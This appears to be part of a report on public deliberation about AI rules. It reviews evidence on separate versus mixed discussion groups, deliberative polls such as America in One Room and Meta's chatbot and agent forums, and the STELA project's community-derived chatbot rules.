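A chairperson who gives everyone equal speaking time would solve only part of the problem. When jurors disagreed with the rest of their group, the group discussed the penalties preferred by white jurors more than those preferred by jurors of colour. Elder and colleagues report that a companion study of the same juries, *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies*, found that dissenters of colour were also much less able to influence the decision than white dissenters with the same view.

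There is therefore good evidence that status affects discussion, though the effect is not universal. Karpowitz and colleagues mention an earlier study of deliberation that found no difference between men and women. Their participants were all white, and the Phoenix recordings date from 1999 to 2001. Neither experiment had a moderator whose job was to draw out quiet people.

The Finnish forum on immigration had moderators, who stepped in if someone dominated the discussion or withdrew from it completely. *Talking with like-minded people* (Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, 2017) examines whether like-minded groups are more equal, using data from the forum's 207 participants. It found that people with more resources, such as education, tended to be more active in both like-minded and mixed groups. But among people with fewer resources, those in like-minded groups felt a greater sense of equality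 than those in mixed groups. The researchers had also expected them to feel more politically capable afterwards, but the benefit they emphasise is the sense of equality.

This result is mixed for defenders of separate groups. The better educated kept their advantage even when group members agreed about immigration, although agreement seems to have made it less uncomfortable. The experiment grouped people by opinion rather than by community, so it cannot show what happens when people share a disadvantage. But people who share an ethnicity or a religion can also differ in education, and meeting separately will not remove that difference.

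### What people say only among themselves

The claim that some needs come up only in separate groups has weaker support. Fraser's history of feminism fits it, since women named and publicised problems that others had treated as private. But this history cannot show whether a well-run mixed forum would have done the same.

*Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) provides a closer test. It examines a consensus conference held in California's Silicon Valley in 2006 on a planned wireless network covering more than 40 cities. In a consensus conference, a small panel of citizens reads briefings, questions experts and writes recommendations all its members accept. Organisers usually recruit a cross-section of the public, but here all 12 panelists came from the groups least likely to have broadband at home: people on low incomes, African Americans, Hispanics,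 older people, disabled people and rural residents. They met over three weekends. A control group of 15 similar people filled in surveys but did not meet.

The panel raised the privacy and security of users and the public's role in planning and overseeing the network, both of which the organisers had left out of the briefing. It also asked that people on the cheapest service get the same speed and privacy protection as those paying full price. A panel of better-off broadband customers might well have overlooked that point.

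The panelists learned a good deal too. The share who could explain the difference between broadband and dial-up rose by 25 percentage points, compared with 7 in the control group, though on a panel this small 25 points is three people. The panelists also became more trusting of other people, although Sunstein had warned that separate discussion could increase alienation.

Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no mixed panel for comparison, so it cannot show that a mixed panel would have missed the same points. The panelists were also less disadvantaged than the word "disempowered" suggests. Seven of the 12 had a college degree. Seven had broadband at home, because the organisers wanted enough people who could judge whether it was worth having.

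Other evidence supports this but doesn't settle the matter. In the experiment on sharing earnings, women talked for longer in all-women groups than in mixed groups with a female majority, while men didn't talk for longer in all-male groups. (The comparison uses minutes because the average share of talking time in a group of five women is always 20%.) This suggests that women held something back in mixed groups, but it doesn't show what. In the Phoenix juries, people of colour spoke more than white jurors about fairness and the harm that companies had done. They therefore had a different perspective, as Young would expect, and they expressed it in mixed company. The problem was that they spoke less overall and others took up less of what they said.

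The evidence that mixed groups give minorities less influence is much stronger than the evidence that they leave minorities unable to say what they need. In a consultation on AI rules, people who already have a clear complaint about chatbots may express it as well in a private survey as in a separate group. The case for separate groups is stronger when people have not yet worked out what bothers them, which is probably common with a technology this new.

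### Is mixed company unpleasant?

Another reason for separate groups is that people may dislike arguing with those who disagree with them, and may not come back. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2021), in *Disagreement and Deliberation*, looked for this in three Finnish experiments with 542 participants in total. One experiment, on nuclear power, used only mixed groups. The other two were the immigration forum and the experiment with like-minded groups on the status of Swedish. After the discussion, participants answered several questions, such as whether it had been pleasant and whether everyone had had a chance to speak. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

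Most people were satisfied. Average satisfaction was 8.35 for nuclear power, 7.45 for immigration and 8.47 for Swedish, although the last figure comes from different questions. On immigration, members of mixed groups were about as satisfied as members of like-minded ones. Holding a view far from the group's average made no significant difference except on nuclear power, where it lowered satisfaction slightly. On nuclear power, predicted satisfaction also fell from about 8.7 in the groups with the least disagreement to about 7.6 in those with the most. An earlier study of health-care discussions in California found that people were happiest with a moderate amount of disagreement, but there was no such peak in the Finnish data.

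Only the nuclear power groups had to vote or write a joint statement. People may enjoy disagreement more when they don't have to settle it. These groups were also larger and had questioned a panel of experts beforehand, so the joint decision is only one possible explanation.

These results count against separating people just to spare them an argument, but they are weaker evidence about differences in status. The only Black person at a table discussing how a chatbot should talk about race is in a different position from someone with an unusual opinion on nuclear power. A participant can also enjoy a discussion in which the others ignored her. In the immigration experiment, people gave an average of 8.05 out of 10 to the statement that others had taken their opinions into account, even though the better-off participants had been more active.

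### Objections to separate groups

Communities contain minorities of their own. If a tenth of a community holds a distinctive view, a random group of ten from that community has a 35% chance of containing nobody who holds it, the same as for a minority of that size in a mixed sample. Members of the broadband panel disagreed sharply about free service for people on low incomes. Some opposed it because they thought that people would not value or use it, or that it would be inferior, while others considered it essential. An organiser who asked one "representative of the underserved" would have heard only one of these views.

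Defenders can reply that this is a reason to recruit varied people within each community and hold more than one session. The broadband panel's minority also kept some influence because everyone had to agree to the recommendations, which called for a "free or discounted" service of the same quality as the full-price one. By the last weekend, all 12 panelists could name an important disagreement within the panel, which suggests they had not suppressed dissent to protect their unity. A single session of an hour or two with no joint decision gives an internal minority less protection.

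Someone also has to decide which identities count. Abdullah, Raphael and Karpowitz (2016), in *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity*, distinguish people who are disempowered by lasting political inequality, by their position on a particular issue, or by deliberation itself. These can be different people. An elderly professor may have plenty of political influence but little say over how chatbots treat older users, while a shy person from a powerful group may lose out only when the discussion begins. The broadband organisers had a fairly objective criterion because they could look up which groups had the lowest rates of home access, but no equally simple figure shows who is worst served by a chatbot's rules.

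Organisers of mixed samples also have to choose which characteristics get a quota, but a mistake does more harm in a separate group. A woman who fills a quota in a mixed group can speak as a nurse, a conservative or a parent if she prefers. If the organisers invite her to a women's group, they have already told her which part of her identity interests them. Karpowitz and colleagues note that addressing people as "Mexican-Americans", for example, can make a shared stake more prominent and polarization more likely. Letting participants choose which group to join would help, though it would make the groups less representative of their communities.

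The hardest objection to answer seems to be that decision-makers may listen politely to a separate group and then ignore it. Equal speech among 12 people does not give them power over the people who write the rules. The broadband panel tried to deal with this by involving outsiders early. The director of the network project sat on its advisory panel, and companies chosen to build the network answered its questions. Outsiders were later asked whether they fully supported the recommendations, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement). Seven experts and advisers averaged 2.00, and 13 people at a later event who had read the recommendations averaged 1.54. These groups are small, and the people who answered may have been the most sympathetic. The scores also measure only approval, and the study does not show that the network changed as a result.

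Fraser saw counterpublics as places for people to regroup before addressing a wider public. Karpowitz and colleagues offer only "two cheers" for separate groups, and defend them as one stage of a process that also exposes their members to other views. A developer that consults a community separately and doesn't explain what it did with the advice gives that community neither a wider public to address nor exposure to other views.

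Finally, separate groups give up the benefits of contact. People who meet across a divide may come to understand one another, and the majority may need this more than the minority does. The study of empathy by Grönlund and colleagues tested part of this idea in the immigration forum. Before and after the discussion, participants rated statements such as whether people should try to put themselves in immigrants' position. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher numbers mean more willingness to consider immigrants' views, the averages were:

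| Initial view | Like-minded groups | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Against immigration | 0.42 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| For immigration | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.60 |

Opponents of immigration gained more empathy in mixed groups than in like-minded ones, but the difference was not significant. Supporters gained empathy only in like-minded groups. The control group did not change. Discussion with balanced information and a moderator thus seems to have increased empathy in most groups, but there is no clear evidence that contact between the two sides added to the effect.

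The experiment tested contact between people with different opinions about immigrants, not contact with immigrants themselves. Meeting someone who describes how a rule affects them might have a stronger effect. It would also leave the explaining to the minority member, who will often be the only one in the group.

Contact changed opinions more than it increased empathy, since opponents of immigration moved much further towards tolerance in mixed groups than in like-minded ones. A minority that wants to change what the majority thinks about a rule will have to meet the majority at some point, and meeting separately first is useful mainly if it improves the minority's chances of persuading the majority later.

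## Deliberative polls: what mixed samples say about AI behaviour

A deliberative poll is one setting where a minority can meet the majority. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Unlike an ordinary poll, which records what people think now, it is meant to estimate what they would think if they had studied the question and discussed it with people unlike themselves. Several technology companies, especially Meta, have used it to ask the public how AI should behave.

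### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers draw a random sample that matches the population and survey its members before they see any material. An advisory committee whose members hold differing views checks a briefing that gives the arguments for and against each proposal. The organisers then assign participants at random to small groups, and a moderator takes each group through the proposals. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Group discussions and expert sessions alternate, usually over a weekend, and everyone then answers the same questionnaire again in private. Unlike the members of a citizens' assembly, participants never vote or write a joint recommendation.

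Where possible, the organisers also recruit a control group, whose members answer both questionnaires but get no briefing and take part in no discussion. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ again as the average ratings before and after, $P$ for the participants and $C$ for the control group, the effect of the event is the difference in differences:

$$D = (\bar{y}_P-\bar{x}_P) - (\bar{y}_C-\bar{x}_C)$$

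In Meta's 2023 forum, for example, Americans rated a proposal to let chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them. On a scale from 0 to 10, the participants' average fell from 5.11 to 4.15, while the control group's fell from 5.14 to 4.77. The participants' average therefore fell by 0.59 points more (0.96 compared with 0.37), so the forum accounts for about three-fifths of their fall.

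Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that this design weakens both usual causes of group polarization. The briefing, the moderator and the experts supply arguments that a one-sided group would miss. Because nobody has to reveal a final position, participants also have less reason to match the rest of the group's views. The method should also make people try harder to be accurate, because they expect to explain their reasons to others, whereas someone defending a party's position tends to look for flaws in the other side's case.

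The private questionnaire cannot be enough on its own, since even anonymous opinions became more extreme in the Colorado experiment. The balance of arguments probably matters more, and random seating provides that balance only on questions that divide the sample fairly evenly. Suppose 80% of the public think a chatbot should ask before using someone's data. About two-thirds of randomly chosen tables of ten will then have at most two people who disagree. Such a table is close to a like-minded group on that question, however varied its members' ages and backgrounds, so the briefing and the experts have to provide the opposing case.

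### America in One Room

The main evidence that mixed discussion narrows partisan gaps comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 526 registered voters met in groups of about 13 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions.

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these as extremely polarized. On each of the 26, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most other members of each party who had a view leaned toward their party's end. After the weekend, the two parties' averages were closer on 22 of the 26. The change was significant relative to the control group on 20, counting one proposal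 that both parties ended up favouring.

The averages for five of the proposals show how the gaps changed:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 to 2.39 | 7.05 to 4.72 | 3.75 to 2.33 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 to 6.34 | 3.26 to 2.57 | 5.05 to 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 to 3.51 | 2.68 to 1.35 | 4.14 to 2.16 |
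| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 to 8.56 | 4.24 to 6.15 | 2.92 to 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 to 7.94 | 3.5 to 2.96 | 4.59 to 4.98 |

In every row of this table, one party moved further in the direction it already leaned, so the gap narrowed without both sides becoming more moderate. Democrats, for instance, became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, but Republicans shifted more in the same direction. Republicans mostly gave way on immigration and Democrats on expensive economic programmes. This is what one would expect if people were responding to the arguments on each proposal rather than splitting the difference.

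Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed. Participants who had started with the most extreme positions warmed the most, and they also moved towards the other side on all 26 polarized proposals. These changes remained significant compared with the control group, which matters because anyone who starts at the end of a scale can only move inwards.

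The experiment's control group had no discussion at all, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole weekend, not of mixing alone. Like-minded groups with the same briefing, moderators and experts might have moved as well. The Finnish immigration forum did compare like-minded and mixed groups, and opponents of immigration moved much further in the mixed ones, so mixing probably explains some of the change in Dallas too.

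*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides indirect evidence on the same point. In the study, 4,088 people either discussed policy proposals with a language model or, as a control, chatted to one about travel. The 65 proposals came from four American deliberative polls, including America in One Room and the American part of Meta's 2023 forum. Conversations about the proposals tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. But the partisan gap, which had shrunk by an average of 0.31 points in the polls, did not shrink after the conversations (+0.03). Overall, opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, whereas the polls had brought them closer together.

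This suggests that hearing new arguments can shift the average opinion, while meeting people who hold those views brings the two sides closer. The comparison is loose because the conversations lasted about ten minutes and the polls lasted a weekend. The rise in spread was also not significantly larger than in the control condition.

It is also unclear how long the narrowing lasts. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching summary of America in One Room, reports that participants eventually returned to their old views but remained more active in civic life. Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects faded, but that participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's more than a year later. If opinions do revert, a company has to decide whether to base its rules on the better-informed views people held at the end of the weekend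 or on their usual views, which they will use to judge the model's behaviour.

### Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots

In October 2023 Meta sponsored a deliberative poll on how chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report the results for 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The polling firm YouGov recruited each country's sample separately, and each country deliberated in its own language, so there were in effect four polls. Participants met by video. Software, rather than a human moderator, managed the queue of speakers, prompted silent participants and stepped in if someone was uncivil.

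The table shows the percentage of participants in favour before and after, on three of the topics. Each participant could choose only one of the disclosure options.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot** | | | | |
| Once, when the user registers | 37 to 43 | 47 to 49 | 39 to 45 | 30 to 39 |
| Periodically | 19 to 22 | 27 to 35 | 29 to 43 | 27 to 37 |
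| In every reply | 28 to 27 | 20 to 12 | 22 to 6 | 34 to 19 |
| **Content that some people might find offensive** | | | | |
| An entertaining character may produce it | 52 to 46 | 38 to 45 | 43 to 49 | 45 to 53 |
| An assistant may produce it | 45 to 37 | 33 to 33 | 38 to 41 | 42 to 38 |
| Any chatbot may, if users are informed | 56 to 50 | 41 to 42 | 48 to 51 | 45 to 51 |
| Chatbots should be inoffensive by default | 66 to 73 | 61 to 66 | 68 to 66 | 63 to 67 |
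| **Perspectives from the user's national organisations** | | | | |
| Use them unless they conflict with human rights or marginalise groups | 53 to 61 | 58 to 70 | 60 to 68 | 51 to 62 |
| Use them regardless | 54 to 44 | 28 to 30 | 34 to 34 | 35 to 39 |

Many people stopped supporting the strictest disclosure option, a reminder in every reply. It was the Americans' first choice before the forum and the least popular of the three options afterwards. On offensive content, Brazilians became more cautious about all three permissive proposals, while Americans became more willing to let an entertaining character cause offence.

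Support for using national perspectives with a human rights exception rose in all four countries. The shift towards including the exception was clearest in Brazil, where people were equally likely to support the rule with and without it before the forum. Afterwards, support was 18 points higher for the version with the exception.

Some of the rises in support come from people who had no opinion before. In Germany, the share who wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default rose by 5 points, but the share who disagreed rose by 7, as "don't know" answers fell from 10% to 2%. The average rating fell slightly, from 6.83 to 6.62. A company that looked only at the percentage in favour would think that Germans had become more supportive of the rule overall.

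### What the control groups change

Many of these results look less secure after a comparison with the control groups. Chang and colleagues compared the participants' changes with the controls' on 36 proposals in each of four countries, 144 comparisons in all. Thirty were significant: seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven at the usual threshold, so the forum clearly had some effect, but it did not detectably move the average on most proposals.

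The forum had no significant effect on support for any of the four proposals on offensive content outside Brazil, where support for offensive replies to informed users fell. The move towards fewer reminders was significant in Spain and the United States. On national perspectives with a human rights exception, the effect was significant only in Spain, at 0.46 points on the 0 to 10 scale. The estimates for Germany (0.45) and the United States (0.44) were almost as large, so the forum may have had an effect there that the samples were too small to confirm. The estimate for Brazil was close to zero.

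The German results are also harder to interpret because participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began. Five of Germany's eight significant effects are on those proposals, and in all five the later change was in the direction that would close the initial gap. For example, participants started 1.1 points lower than the controls on whether informed users should be free to use chatbots for romantic relationships, and then rose by 0.5. They may have been persuaded, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

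The best-supported findings concern privacy. Support for using past conversations without telling the user fell in every country, and the drop was significant in Brazil, Spain and the United States. Support for using them when the user knows and can delete them rose significantly in the same three countries.

That second result is group polarization by the definition used for like-minded groups, because the samples already favoured the proposal, with averages between 7 and 8, and discussion moved them further in the same direction. A deliberative poll therefore does not prevent such shifts. Fishkin's claim is better understood to be that a shift is more likely to reflect the merits of the case if participants have heard a fair version of the other side. Whether it does depends on how good the opposing arguments in the briefing were.

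### Did subgroups converge?

If mixed discussion brings people together, it should also narrow the gaps between groups such as men and women, or young and old. The results are uneven. People who had used chatbots and people who had not generally moved towards each other, but in Spain they moved slightly apart on offensive content. In the United States, the large differences between people over and under 45 narrowed a little.

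Some gender gaps narrowed after discussion, and others widened. In Spain, men were initially 19 points more favourable than women to allowing romantic relationships with chatbots, but the gap fell to 12 points as women moved towards the men's position. In Brazil, the gap on whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from 7 points to 14, as men became more favourable and women less so. In Germany, men were about 20 points more willing than women to allow offensive content, and that gap barely changed after a weekend of discussion.

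Many of these comparisons involve very few people. Chang and colleagues report that Spaniards with only primary education were 30 to 40 points less likely than others to want predictable answers from information chatbots, but this group was only about 1% of the 414 Spanish participants, or roughly four people. In Germany, the views of 18- to 24-year-olds on offensive content moved away from everyone else's, but there were only about 28 people in that age group. The control comparisons also cover whole countries, not subgroups, so nobody can tell how much of any change in a gap between subgroups came from the discussion.

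Deliberation in America in One Room narrowed many of the large partisan gaps among participants. Chatbot rules had not yet become a partisan question in 2023, so deliberation on them had fewer entrenched gaps to close. If men and women differ because they expect a chatbot that may cause offence to treat them differently, more discussion may only make the difference clearer, and an organiser shouldn't count that as a failure.

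### From chatbots to agents

Later polls covered AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes a forum held in October 2024 with nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and 1,033 controls. The participants discussed how far agents should act on their own initiative, personalise their behaviour and seem humanlike. The forum extended the series to countries that consultations run from the United States and Europe often leave out, although each country's sample was again small.

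The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 poll, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, concerned Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as employment, health care and housing. The lab recruited 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A sample of 52 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points, so the Colorado group could reveal only very lopsided opinions. The questions are also only loosely related to a model specification, since they are about what the law should require of the companies that build and use such systems.

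The industry-wide forum of November 2025 dealt with questions closer to the rules for a model. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India took part, and Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were involved. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of agents handling medical or financial matters. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to the user's culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted agents to ask about that culture rather than infer it from location or language.

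These findings are unusually easy to turn into rules because each comes with a condition. An agent may make a payment if the user approves it first, and it should ask about local norms before assuming them. Asking also helps the agent serve minorities within a country, since an agent that guesses from location will tend to assume the majority's culture.

In the same month, Meta held a separate forum on wearable AI, such as glasses with a camera and an assistant. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that among the forum's 319 American participants, support for capturing content only when the user directs it rose from 73% to 86%. The share who wanted no rules for the use of AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. Only 24% thought that companies should decide how people use the glasses in public, although Meta sponsored the forum to inform its own decisions.

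Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced a 2026 industry-wide forum with more companies and a wider range of questions.

### Who comes, and who is too few to notice

A deliberative poll's authority depends on its sample, and many people drop out before the discussion. In 2023 YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 took part, which is 39% of those invited and about 9% of those interviewed.

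The people in the control group had also expressed interest, which makes them a fairer comparison than a fresh sample. But 74% of the controls completed the second survey, so the participants went through a stricter filter. People who had a free weekend and liked discussion were presumably more likely to pass it.

YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population on age, gender and education, and in the United States on race as well. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results generalise to the four populations, which seems too strong. This weighting can't make up for a shortage of people who distrust technology companies and ignored the invitation. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, about 60% of participants had already used it or something similar, which suggests that the samples were more interested in AI than the public was.

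National averages can also hide the views of small minorities. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about 20 members among the 393 American participants. If all 20 opposed a proposal and 65% of everyone else supported it, overall support would still be 62%. The published breakdowns for 2023 cover gender, age, education and chatbot use, so they would not show such a split by race, religion or disability. The people a chatbot is most likely to offend often belong to such minorities.

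A member of such a minority can still raise her concerns in the discussion. But Meta describes groups of eight to ten, so she will usually be the only member of that minority in her group, and a table of percentages will show her influence only if she changed many people's minds.

### From a percentage to a rule

Participants in a deliberative poll do not write rules, so someone else has to turn the percentages into instructions for a model. This can be difficult, as the 2023 results on disclosure show. In the United States, the most popular option, with 39%, was to tell users once, at registration, but 56% wanted repeated reminders, either periodically or in every reply. These results could support either rule, and the same is true in Brazil and Spain. The poll cannot settle which rule to choose, because participants didn't give a second choice.

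Majorities can also support rules that conflict. After the forum, 55% of Americans wanted chatbots to draw on the views of international organisations even if these contradicted national ones. But 62% wanted them to draw on the views of the user's national organisations, with the human rights exception, and 58% favoured perspectives from the country where the chatbot was made. If an American user asks a chatbot made abroad about a vaccine on which the World Health Organization and a US agency disagree, the chatbot still needs an order of priority among these three rules.

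Even with the popular exception for human rights, somebody has to decide which organisations marginalise a group, and people who agree on the principle may disagree about nearly every case. Participants would have had to face some of these problems if their discussion had to produce a text. Fishkin deliberately does not require one, because people who must agree on a text may go along with the others. His method protects individual opinions but leaves the drafting to the sponsor.

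### When the sponsor sets the questions

The companies that will act on the results also decide much of what the public is asked. In 2023, Meta chose the four countries for the poll, all of which have many Meta users. The agenda had twelve questions about how chatbots should behave, but none about whether a company should release a chatbot or who should check that the chatbot follows the rules.

The wording of a proposal also affects how people respond to it. Majorities in all four countries approved of letting chatbots use "conversational tactics" to get users to express their deepest thoughts and feelings "to offer the greatest potential support", provided that users were informed. This wording mentions a benefit to users but not how a company benefits when people confide in its product. The briefing gave arguments on both sides, which may have reduced the effect of this wording, but a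 proposal to use the same tactics "to keep users engaged" would probably have received less support.

In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examine the purpose, remit and outcome of deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned, and compare them with the wider aims of deliberative democracy. These details matter because even a forum with a fair sample, an accurate briefing and polite participants can leave the company free to choose an easy topic and ignore an inconvenient answer.

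The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises AI companies for defining democracy as deliberation among randomly selected people, which is only one part of it. Citizens can also organise, campaign and remove leaders who ignore them, whereas participants in a company's weekend forum have no such power after it ends.

The organisers reply that the realistic alternative is for executives to decide alone. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped run Meta's forums, argues that companies should ask users directly as well as listening to their own executives. It reports that the forums were feasible, allowed informed discussion and produced recommendations that a company could act on.

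There are also some safeguards against the sponsor's influence. Stanford publishes the final results, and outside academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for the industry-wide forum. This makes it harder to slant the information or hide a result. It does less to limit the sponsor's control over topics, which a company could address by letting an outside body or the participants add some of the proposals.

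In all ten national samples for which Stanford reports figures from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, the share of participants who thought that AI had a positive impact on their lives rose during the forum, by between 1 point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. Many participants tried a chatbot for the first time, so they may have learned what the technology could do for them. A critic could answer that events sponsored by an AI company tend to make people view AI more favourably. A forum on the same topic with an independent sponsor and a briefing from another source would help decide between these explanations.

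### What companies say they changed

Meta says the forums inform its products and policies, that the effects may take time, and that it publishes updates on what it has done. The concrete example on its main page about the forums is mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Meta says its 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse played a direct role in the decision to offer it. Mute assist is a real change, but it concerns moderating virtual spaces rather than how an AI model should answer.

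After the industry-wide forum, Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the participants' views underlined the importance of the company's existing priorities of security, privacy and safeguards. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, talked about making agents responsive to their users. In these statements, neither executive named a rule that their company had added, dropped or rewritten because of what participants said. OpenAI did change its Model Spec because of its survey, but the survey involved no discussion.

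## Rules drawn from single communities: STELA and community models

In STELA (SocioTEchnical Language agent Alignment), Bergman and colleagues showed people chatbot replies, asked what was wrong with the replies, and rewrote the complaints as rules. A deliberative poll, by contrast, produces percentages that someone at the company then has to turn into rules. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the researchers held eight focus groups with 44 people in the United States: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asians, 11 African Americans and nine Latina/o/x people. They chose these communities partly for their history of marginalisation and partly because they could recruit them for a first study.

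### From sample dialogues to 38 rules

Experts on online abuse, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, listed themes in hostile speech about each community, such as calling Latino people "illegals". The researchers gave these themes to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, which wrote both sides of conversations in which a user provokes a chatbot into an inappropriate reply. Chinchilla produced hundreds of conversations per theme, and the researchers picked six to ten for discussion in each session. The researchers wanted borderline cases that people would argue about, so they left out replies that were plainly harmless or very toxic, and reworded some of the harsher passages.

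In the second stage, participants rated each reply on the seven-point scale at home, discussed it by video, and then rated it again anonymously. In the first of each community's two sessions, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers to help choose dialogues for the second session.

One dialogue in the African American groups was about the shortage of African Americans in the technology industry. The chatbot blamed unequal access to computers and the internet due to "socio-economic factors". A participant called this "partly correct" but said it ignored that state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools". In a dialogue for the Southeast Asian groups, the chatbot told a user from a rural area that they would probably qualify for a scholarship, then reversed itself after learning they had worked as a software engineer.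 Participants objected that it had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage someone from applying to university at all. Several of the final rules address such complaints, for example by requiring the chatbot to note when a social or political issue is nuanced and to point users towards useful outside resources.

In the third stage, two researchers separately drafted rules from participants' objections and their suggestions for better replies. They drew no rules from comments that a reply was fine. They kept rules that only one of them had spotted, and at the end they merged similar rules from different sessions. This procedure favours coverage. The list records what somebody objected to, but not how many people agreed or how much they cared.

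Finally, four experts, one for each community, compared the rules with the quotations behind them. Participants did not do this check. A further review covered legal standards and human rights, but the researchers kept its suggestions out of the ruleset because that review was not designed to follow participants' views.

### Comparison with developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their 38 rules with three lists published by developers: 57 principles for Anthropic's Claude, 23 rules for DeepMind's Sparrow and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. They sorted every rule into ten categories. A rule could belong to more than one category, so the 38 rules produced 47 codings. The table shows the percentage of each list's codings that fell into each category.

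| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Helpful | 19.1 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Considerate | 12.8 | 15.9 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Humble (admits uncertainty, avoids assumptions) | 12.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Factual | 10.6 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Harmless | 10.6 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Honest | 10.6 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 0 |
| Formal | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0 |
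| Respects human rights | 0 | 11.0 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Deferential (obedient, does not seek power) | 0 | 11.0 | 0 | 0 |

(The published table prints a count of nine human rights rules for STELA beside a share of 0.0%. The other categories already add up to 47, so the nine is almost certainly a misprint.)

The clearest difference is in impartiality, which accounts for a fifth of STELA's codings and none of Claude's. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people who are used to having their experience dismissed may especially want a chatbot not to dismiss it, though they admit this is conjecture. Part of the gap comes from how the rules were categorised. A STELA rule against prejudice towards racial or religious groups counts as impartial, while a Claude principle about freedom from discrimination counts as respecting human rights. But the difference is probably real, because even if all nine of Claude's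 human rights codings counted as impartiality, they would make up only 11% of its total, about half of STELA's share.

The gap in harmlessness is weaker evidence about what the communities wanted. The researchers had removed the most toxic replies, so participants had less harm to complain about. The dialogues also all dealt with offensive or careless speech about a community, which gave participants little reason to propose rules about weapons or AI systems seeking power, topics a developer's list has to cover. The zero in the last row therefore doesn't show that participants didn't care about those topics.

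The transcripts are more informative than the percentages. Participants complained repeatedly that the chatbot made claims without backing them up. They also wanted it to be polite, but several insisted that it should never sacrifice truth for politeness. A developer could learn from these explanations even if it already had rules on these subjects.

### Differences between the communities

Bergman and colleagues also counted each community's rules separately. The table lists these counts, then their sum, then the number of rules in the merged ruleset.

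| Category | African American | Southeast Asian | Latina/o/x | Women | Sum | Merged ruleset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 9 |
| Impartial | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 18 | 10 |
| Factual | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| Humble | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Honest | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Considerate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Harmless | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Formal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
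| Total | 27 | 30 | 21 | 21 | 99 | 47 |

The women's groups put the most emphasis on consideration, especially towards people of different identities, abilities and body types. The Southeast Asian groups produced the most rules about helpfulness. But most of these differences amount to two or three codings, and each community discussed dialogues written about itself. The Southeast Asian groups discussed a chatbot that gave someone bad advice about a scholarship, which may explain why they asked for better advice. To separate the effect of the community from that of the material, the researchers would have had to show all four communities some of the same dialogues.

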